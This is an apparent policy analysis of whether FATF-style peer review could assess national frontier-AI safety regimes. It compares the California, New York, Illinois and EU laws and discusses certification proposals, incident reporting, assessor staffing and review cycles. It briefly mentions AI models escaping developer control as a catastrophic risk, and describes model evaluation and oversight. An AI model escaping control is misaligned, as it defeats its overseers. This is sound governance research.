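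The same overlap affects most countries that CTED visits, because the FATF or a regional body also evaluates their laws on terrorist financing. A better test would compare how quickly visited and unvisited states made the same improvements in areas that the FATF does not rate, such as border control. Researchers would have to allow for the fact that states that agree to a visit may differ from those that don't. To do this well, they would also need to know what CTED recommended, but most of its reports are confidential.

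## Applying the model to national AI safety rules: ratings, evidence and consequences

No agreed global standard for AI safety exists, so peer reviewers have nothing to rate a country against. Governments have endorsed several international texts on AI, but many of these rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven launched in 2023, asks developers to "work towards" responsible reporting of incidents. A reviewer could hardly rate a country on this request, because it sets no deadline and names no authority to receive reports.

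A few jurisdictions have more precise laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. Any global standard would probably borrow from these laws.

### What frontier developers must do now

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment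 of the risks from models they use internally.

New York and Illinois copied most of this, including the definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, gives developers less time to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds yearly independent audits, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

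The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for its strictest duties. Providers of models above this threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

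| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two or five days for some incidents under a code of practice |
| **If lives are in immediate danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in Article 55 |
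| **Outside check** | Developers describe their use of outside assessors | Same as California | Yearly independent audit | Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

An FATF-style assessor would find several weaknesses in the American laws. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking the promises it makes there. Two companies can therefore both comply while accepting very different levels of risk, and the one that promises more is easier to find in breach.

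The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the California developer would not have to report a theft as an incident if it had not yet hurt anyone.

The penalties look small too. A first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to receive one. In California and New York, smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but these laws set no civil penalty for those that don't.

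Congress has passed no comparable law. When the governor of Illinois signed his state's act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act, according to the Daily Herald. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard because the largest developers operate nationwide. That may be true for companies, but in a review of the United States, the federal delegation would have to answer for state laws it did not write, and it could not promise other governments that California would amend its own.

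China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI focus instead on public services that could sway opinion. Providers of these services must undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. The measures exempt companies that build generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, whereas California's law covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally. Negotiators would first have to agree on whether a global standard should cover such models.

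### Proposals for an international check

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI. The closest to FATF-style peer review is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that a new organisation certify countries rather than companies. The organisation would check whether a country had adopted agreed minimum rules and could enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect the check to include outcomes similar to the 11 that the FATF uses.

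Their plan is also partly modelled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of the international standard, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Under the AI version, certified countries would refuse to import goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

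Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of each country's own certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk its own access to markets. The proposal also helps small states that cannot afford an expert regulator, because they could ask the new organisation to monitor their companies directly.

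In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar argues that the Hiroshima process could grow as the FATF did, from a G7 project to a body that includes China. Shankar compares AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, with financial intelligence units. The comparison is useful for considering how such bodies could share methods, but banks must by law report to an intelligence unit, while a safety institute may depend on a developer's goodwill. Shankar also accepts that the FATF's grey list does not transfer easily to AI.

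Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty requiring developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt a project whose risks were unacceptable. These powers are much stronger than any the FATF has, and the system would be closer to international inspection than to peer review, because the network would judge companies directly.

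Maas and Villalobos warn that proposals for new treaties often underestimate how much world politics has changed since governments set up the organisations those proposals copy. States now tend to extend existing bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements. This favours starting as the FATF did, since its Recommendations have never been a treaty.

### An illustration: rating a duty to report incidents

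Suppose governments agreed that every country should require frontier developers to report serious AI incidents. The standard, country and figures in this example are invented, but the rating scales are the FATF's.

| Criterion | The country's law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** The law defines serious incidents and includes near misses, such as the theft of a model that has not yet harmed anyone | Covers both harm and near misses | Met |
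| **2.** Developers must report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Sets these deadlines | Met |
| **3.** An authority can demand records and impose dissuasive penalties on any developer that fails to report | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, but only for large developers | Mostly met |
| **4.** Employees and the public can report incidents directly, and employees have protection from retaliation | Provides a confidential channel and bans retaliation | Met |

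Only one of the country's six frontier developers is too small to fine, so the assessors consider the gap minor and rate the country largely compliant.

The assessors then turn to the outcome: *the authorities learn of serious AI incidents quickly and use what they learn to prevent more of them.* The country supplies its records for the past three years, and the assessors also look for incidents by asking foreign regulators, security researchers and former employees.

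| Evidence from three years | Number |
|---|---|
| **Reports the authority received** | 24 |
| **Reports that arrived on time** | 9 |
| **Developers that never reported anything** | 3 of 6 |
| **Reports the authority investigated** | 2 |
| **Warnings it sent to other developers** | 0 |
| **Reports of a fault that another developer had already reported** | 5 |
| **Incidents the assessors found elsewhere** | 12 |
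| **Of those 12, incidents the authority already had on file** | 3 |

The last two rows allow a rough estimate of how much the authority is missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

**estimated incidents = reports received × incidents found elsewhere ÷ incidents on both lists**

The authority knew of 3 of the 12 incidents that the assessors found independently, or a quarter. If it knew of the same share of all incidents, its 24 reports would imply a total of about 96 (24 × 12 ÷ 3).

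The estimate is unreliable because so few incidents are on both lists. With four matches instead of three it would fall to 72, and with two it would rise to 144. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. The most dramatic incidents would probably appear on both lists, in which case the true total would be higher than 96. The assessors could mention the estimate, but they shouldn't base the rating on it.

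The assessors rate the outcome low because most reports came late and the authority investigated only two. The five repeated faults matter most, since a warning after the first report might have prevented them.

The government would probably object that three developers reported nothing because nothing went wrong. That could be true, but under the FATF's approach the country would have to demonstrate it, for instance by showing that the authority had inspected those developers' records. The government could also argue for a moderate rating because the authority did learn of some incidents. This argument is stronger, but the authority can't show that it used what it learned to prevent another incident.

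To improve its rating, the country needs enough staff to read the reports and warn other developers, not a new law. The EU may face a similar problem with its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The report's judgment is a forecast about capacity and doesn't show that the office has failed.

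Real assessors might have far fewer incidents to work with. If a country defined incidents as narrowly as California does, it could go years without a report, and assessors could not tell whether there had been no incidents or companies had failed to report them. They could instead give the authority a simulated incident and watch what it does in the first 72 hours.

### Evidence beyond the developers' own account

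Most evidence about an AI incident originates inside the company. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the early signs are often scattered and short-lived, and that systems may overwrite them before the company realises something has happened. An assessor who arrives three years later can't recover what was overwritten. Reviewers should therefore check whether a country makes developers keep records of these signs before anything goes wrong.

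Overlapping laws could give reviewers more than one record of an incident. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Reviewers could compare these reports, much as participants in the Kimberley Process compare export and import figures. If the EU had a report that New York lacked, the developer might have broken New York's law, or the two laws might define incidents differently. But all the reports would come from the same developer, so comparing them would not reveal anything it had hidden from every regulator.

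Employees are a more independent source. California bans retaliation against employees who tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The ban covers only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Reviewers could ask to meet current and former staff without their managers or government officials present, as FATF assessors can with banks.

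The auditors in Illinois will have better access than most outsiders. Developers must show them unredacted versions of everything published under the act, but can require auditors to read it on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers whether the company has substantially complied with its transparency and risk-management duties, but does not certify that the model is safe.

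AI safety institutes can test the models themselves, but Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's wording can greatly alter the result. They also quote the British institute's view that such tests can't currently certify a system as safe. One failed test can disprove a developer's claim that a safeguard always works, but even many passed tests can't confirm it.

Computer hardware leaves more reliable traces. Trager and colleagues propose licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for every chip they bought and report customers that were training frontier models. A reviewer could compare chip makers' sales with the operators' accounts, and those accounts with the training that developers had declared. A large gap might reveal an undeclared model. But developers could try to avoid detection by spreading the work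 across several smaller data centres. Chip records also wouldn't reveal an incident involving a known model.

### Trade secrets and security

The three American states let developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must normally describe what kind of information it has removed and why, and keep the full text for at least five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws.

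Foreign reviewers might not be able to see incident reports either. California and Illinois allow the reports to be shared with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but don't list foreign governments or international organisations. New York's law lets its office share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which might allow some access. An agreement on peer review would therefore have to include a right to see the reports, and some legislatures would have to change their laws.

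Governments have reason to be cautious about granting that right. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets, and they expect some to try the same with AI. Peer review assessors would be officials of other governments, and a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help a rival company or an attacker.

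But reviewers of the state don't need most of these details. They need to know when an incident happened, when the authority heard about it and what it did next. In the invented example, reviewers could report that 15 of 24 notifications were late without describing any weakness in a model. Concealing which companies were late would be harder, because a country may have only two or three frontier developers and anyone in the industry could guess.

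Some incident figures will become public anyway, because California must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. New York follows in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. All three states will leave out anything that would compromise security or trade secrets.

### Who would impose consequences

No industry could enforce AI safety findings in quite the way banks enforce FATF findings. The closest equivalents are those who control access to chips, cloud computing and markets.

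Only a few countries produce the most advanced chips, and customs officers can stop a physical product. Withholding chips therefore gives the producing countries power over everyone else, but very little over one another. The threat would hardly worry the United States, whose companies design many of these chips and which is home to several leading AI developers. Governments also restrict chip exports for reasons unrelated to safety rules, and Trager and colleagues accept that a certificate would probably be necessary for access but not sufficient. A country might then carry out every reform its reviewers asked for and still not get the chips, which would give it little reason to cooperate.

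Cloud companies resemble banks more closely, because they serve customers in many countries and can refuse service. Shankar suggests that governments could limit access to cloud computing or advanced AI in countries where its use is risky, but only after the G7 had agreed much more closely on AI policy and data protection. Companies might leave small markets to avoid the paperwork, as some banks have done. A hospital could lose a service it relies on because its government failed to regulate a developer the hospital has never dealt with.

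Restricting market access is the consequence most likely to affect powerful countries. The EU can already fine developers and restrict their models wherever the company has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports. These powers apply to companies and don't depend on a peer review. But a poor review of a country could lead the Commission to examine that country's developers more closely, much as banks ask more questions about transfers from a grey-listed country. Those developers would then have a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

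The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would go much further, and it would be hard to apply. It might cover a car because the manufacturer had used a model from an uncertified country to write some of the car's software, which customs officers could not see by looking at the car. Software also crosses borders without passing through customs. And because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, a country cut off from new chips could still use a copy of someone else's model.

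Rivalry between the leading AI states is a more basic obstacle. Nuclear inspections are easier to agree on because nuclear powers share an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues see less common ground on AI. They also admit that if one key state left their system, others might follow. Every remaining member would have to restrict trade with the state that had left, a rule that otherwise strengthens the system but would then make it more fragile. If that state were the United States or China, many governments would probably give up their certificate rather than restrict trade with it.

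A safer start would therefore be to publish ratings and let each government decide how to respond. The main AI powers could join more easily, but the ratings might have little effect, since Morse found no clear sign that poor FATF ratings alone sped up new laws.

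## Who could review national AI regimes, and how often

Even ratings that carry no penalty need assessors whom governments and developers would take seriously. An FATF-style team of five or six people would have to cover at least four kinds of work.

| Skill | What the assessor would judge | Likely sources | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model evaluation** | Whether the government's tests would reveal a dangerous capability | AI safety institutes; independent evaluators | Both often depend on developers for access to unreleased models |
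| **Information security** | Whether the authorities would notice that someone had stolen a model | Cybersecurity agencies; former laboratory staff | They may owe secrecy to a government or an old employer |
| **Regulation** | Whether inspections and penalties change what developers do | AI regulators; supervisors of banks, airlines or medicines | Very few have ever supervised a frontier developer |
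| **Law** | Whether the rules cover the right companies and conduct | Justice ministries; universities | Academics may know the statute better than its enforcement |

The assessors would have to judge whether a government's own testers are competent, not test any models themselves. That is easier, but it still takes someone who has done the work, and model evaluation includes several specialisms. At NIST, the US standards institute, one team works only on what models can do in chemistry and biology. A biologist who can spot an unrealistic test of laboratory skills may know little about how a model could break into a computer network. A small team can't include every specialist, so it would probably have to consult some of them for a few days by video.

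### Where the assessors could come from

AI safety institutes are the obvious first source of reviewers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, and its leaders included people who had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. AISI could probably lend two people for much of a year without great trouble. An institute that lent its only expert on biological risks would have to stop that work until the expert came back.

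The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also has a conflict of interest that disclosure would not fix. NIST's list of CAISSI's official tasks includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a CAISSI official on a team reviewing the EU would be assessing rules that CAISSI has a duty to resist.

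Regulators know how to run inspections and how companies try to evade them. But laws on frontier AI developers are so new that hardly anyone has enforced them. For the first few years, a good bank or aviation supervisor might be a more useful reviewer than an AI regulator who has never issued a penalty.

Independent evaluators have more practice with the models. Demand for them is rising because California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The developers Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about both the science and the field's independence. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission for future work also has a reason not to criticize a regulator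 the developer likes.

Former laboratory staff know where a company would hide a problem, but they may also own its shares or hope to return. Barring reviewers from holding shares is fairly simple. A cooling-off period is harder to get right, because someone who left a laboratory two years ago may no longer know how it trains or tests its models.

Past employment can also cause political trouble even without a financial conflict of interest. Collin Burns, whom the Trump administration appointed to head the US centre in April 2026, lasted less than a week. Officials forced Burns out over earlier work at Anthropic, with which the administration was then in dispute, according to Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). A government that won't accept a former Anthropic employee to head its own agency is unlikely to welcome one on a foreign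 review team.

Pay is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a reviewing body that borrows staff from governments doesn't have to match a laboratory's salary. It does have to persuade a government to lend specialists who were hard to hire. AISI pays its specialists far more than ordinary civil servants. One advert, preserved in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered up to £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 special allowance. Even so, the institute has lost senior people. Its *Careers* page now lists Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist in June, as a former chief scientist.

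### Clearance and access to models

Security vetting would rule out some of the best candidates. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and not every job there requires vetting. The two lower levels of British vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A specialist who moved from Toronto to London last year might therefore be allowed to test models but not to read the intelligence about who is trying to steal them. A British clearance also doesn't oblige the US or Chinese government to share classified information.

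Unreleased models are harder still to access, as even Britain, a close ally of the United States, found in September 2026. Its AISI has usually tested leading American models before their release. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched three new models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official justified it by saying "they're American companies".

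The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to the Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain lacked assured access for less than three weeks, but all institutes that rely on American models will have noticed how easily Washington could interrupt their access. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new models from the two developers.

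Assessors of the American regime would need the authorities' test records and correspondence, but could do without access to the models. A low rating could, however, harm the institutes that lend the assessors. A British official about to propose one for the United States would know that AISI depends on American goodwill for access to the next model.

### Reviewers who will never face the same review

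The FATF can ask assessors from Malaysia and Singapore to review each other's countries because both have banks. Far fewer countries have a frontier AI developer. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that, up to the end of 2024, only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to build the most capable models. Most reviewers of national AI regimes would therefore come from countries that will never face the same examination.

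Officials from countries with no AI developers would lack the restraint that comes from knowing their own country will be reviewed in turn. Such an official could demand that another government inspect every training run, and that government could reply that the official's country has never had to carry out such inspections.

One gain is that a Kenyan assessor reviewing the United States need not fear that it will retaliate by criticising Kenya's oversight of frontier developers, because Kenya has none. But Kenya may want chips, cloud services or early access to models, which give the United States other ways to reward a friendly report.

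The United States and China are each other's only real peers in this field, and their officials best understand what a frontier regulator does. But mutual assessment between them is probably the least likely arrangement, because each government would suspect the other's assessors of collecting secrets. Kerry and colleagues describe cooperation between the two on AI as tentative and narrow.

Negotiators could restore some mutuality by widening the standard to include duties for every country, such as protecting its data centres, warning hospitals and power companies about faulty models, and acting on warnings from abroad. Every reviewer's country would then face review on at least some duties. This seems worth doing, though it would make each review longer, and being reviewed on hospital warnings wouldn't give a country's officials experience of policing a trillion-dollar company.

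The EU complicates the count further. Under an April 2022 draft of its procedures, the FATF expects each member state to supply information on any EU rules that apply to it and to help assessors meet the relevant EU bodies. If AI reviews worked the same way, 27 separate teams could put the same questions to the same office in Brussels, since the Commission enforces the rules on the largest models. It would be simpler to review the EU as one participant, as the Kimberley Process does, and review member states only on the duties they carry out themselves.

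### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up in November 2024, could supply reviewers. Its ten current members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on long-term priorities and names Britain as the network's coordinator.

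The network's latest joint work is technical guidance for outside evaluators. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing a test that fits its purpose, making results comparable, keeping proper logs and "capability elicitation", which means trying different instructions and tools until the model does as well as it can. Testers who skip elicitation may wrongly judge a model harmless because they prompted it poorly.

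Peer reviewers could take a national institute's last five evaluations and check whether the testers had seriously tried to elicit the models' capabilities, much as FATF assessors look at case files. Canada's institute has argued for publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. Reviewers would have to make a similar distinction in their own reports.

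But judging a government is a very different task from agreeing on how to measure a model. The members' institutes are mostly testers, and the guidance is not binding. The US centre has said it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026). If members had to adopt critical reports on one another, their scientists would probably be somewhat less frank with each other. The network would do better to supply methods and trained people and leave the verdicts to another body.

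### A small permanent staff

Reviewing the network's ten members would not take many people. With six assessors on each team, reviewing every member once in six years would require filling 60 places, or ten a year. Reviewing every member once in two years would require filling 30 a year. AISI alone employs more than three times that many technical people, though a single country could hardly supply all the assessors.

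A permanent international staff would have the experience that borrowed officials often lack, and each government that accepted its members would need to vet them only once. Twenty specialists paid at the top British rate would cost £2.9 million a year before pensions and travel, which is small compared with AISI's budget of roughly $80 million.

Political interest in international oversight of AI is growing. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Kerry and colleagues think that consolidating AI governance in one place would be premature, because a loose collection of bodies can adapt faster and survives the failure of any one of them. This is an argument against a global regulator, but it applies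 little to a staff of twenty who organise reviews and don't make the rules.

The United States and China might both refuse to let such a staff in, or to show test results to employees drawn from a rival state. A mixture of the two models looks more promising. Permanent staff would run the process and remember how they judged the last country, while borrowed officials would choose the ratings. The reviewed state could object to a particular person if it gave reasons, as MONEYVAL's members can.

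### Fifteen months is a long time in AI

An FATF review takes a little over 14 months from the country's first submission of documents to the Plenary debate: about seven months before the visit, three weeks in the country and at least 29 weeks afterwards. Assembling the documents takes a few more weeks, so the whole process lasts about 15 months and is repeated every six years.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Over a 15-month review, this compounds as follows:

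**fall in cost = 13^(15/12) ≈ 25**

A task that cost $1,000 when the country filled in its questionnaire would cost about $40 when the members adopted the report. Publication can take longer still. In Latvia's case, 22 months passed between the written submission and the published report, and over that period the same rate implies a fall of about 110-fold. (Over a full six-year cycle it gives a factor of nearly five million, which is mainly a reason not to extrapolate it for six years.)

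As models get cheaper, more people can afford to use them, including people the regulator has never heard of. A law that covers six large developers might reach nearly everyone with a dangerous capability when a review starts but a much smaller share by the time it ends. But much of what peer reviewers examine has little to do with the price of running a model. An authority that lacks the staff to read incident reports in January may well still lack them the following spring.

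But national regimes can also change quickly. If assessors had reviewed American AI oversight on the timetable of the country's last FATF evaluation, a visit in March 2026 would have led to a report adopted in October. Between those dates, the US centre lost two directors, and Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, then relented. On 9 October, a new presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents. Days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to two officials, including the National Cyber Director. Some people see this as a threat to the centre's independence, and others as a chance of more money and attention.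 Either way, a report describing the position in March would have been largely out of date by the time it was adopted.

The FATF's rules on changing standards would add to the delay. Its April 2022 draft judges a country by the standard in force when its written submission is due, and leaves later revisions to the follow-up process. This is fair because countries need to know what they will be judged on, but a new AI requirement could go unchecked for several years. The AI standard could avoid some of this delay by requiring authorities to use whatever testing methods the network uses at the time, so that adopting a better method wouldn't need a new negotiation.

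### Faster forms of review

The simplest remedy is a **yearly data return**. Each government would report how many people it has who can test models, how many incidents it heard about, how late the reports were and how long it waited for access to each major new model. A couple of analysts could compile the answers. The returns would be shallow and self-reported, and governments would soon learn which figures look good, as German banks learned to file more reports of suspicious transactions. Reviewers could discourage such gaming by asking each country for the files behind three randomly chosen entries. The paperwork would burden small countries more, so those without AI developers should have a shorter form.

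**Reviews triggered by events** would go deeper. The Kimberley Process has them, but its team reached Zimbabwe eight months after the army's operation began. To respond faster, an AI body would need a list of vetted assessors and advance consent from governments. It would also have to pay assessors to stay available, even in quiet years.

What triggers a review also affects fairness. If reported incidents bring inspectors, governments have a reason to avoid learning of them. A serious incident should therefore trigger a review no matter who reveals it, and reviewers should treat it more severely if a journalist exposed it than if the authority disclosed it. New capabilities raise a different problem. If every frontier release triggered a review, the three American models released on 22 September would have triggered three in one day. A better trigger would be the first model to pass an agreed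 danger threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The United States would still face far more reviews than any other country because more of the risk is there. American officials may not accept that reasoning, so the trigger should not depend on a consensus that includes them.

**Short thematic reviews** would ask one question of every country within the same few months, for example what the authorities do in the first 72 hours after someone steals a model. Three assessors spending a week in each of ten countries would need 30 person-weeks on site. Ten full FATF visits, with five or six assessors for three weeks each, would need 150 to 180. Judgements should also be more consistent, since the same three people would see every country. However, a thematic review could miss serious weaknesses outside its theme. A government that knew the theme a year ahead could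 also rehearse for it, but a few weeks' notice would be enough for the review to go ahead.

The last remedy is to **rate how well a regulator adapts**, because that finding would go out of date more slowly. Assessors could ask whether the regulator can change its thresholds without a new statute, and whether it changed how it tests models after the last serious incident. They could also measure how long officials wait for access to models. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the US agency defending critical infrastructure still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

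Speed alone would be a poor test. The American government moved very fast when it forced Mythos off the market in June 2026. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre that evaluates such models was only peripherally involved, and describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Assessors would have to judge the evidence behind a decision, which leaves more room for favouritism than counting days. Rich countries would also tend to score better because they can afford spare staff. It would be fairer to give a small country credit for an agreement to borrow another country's testers in an emergency.

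None of these replaces a full review, because none would show how the laws, the testers and the regulator work together. But countries with frontier developers could have a full review every two or three years. The FATF's cycle takes six years partly because it has around forty members and its Plenary normally discusses two or three reports at a time, or up to nine a year. At that rate, a body with ten members could review them all in under two years. When scheduling reviews, the FATF also puts the time since a country's last evaluation ahead of risk. An AI body should put risk first and start with the countries that have the most capable models.
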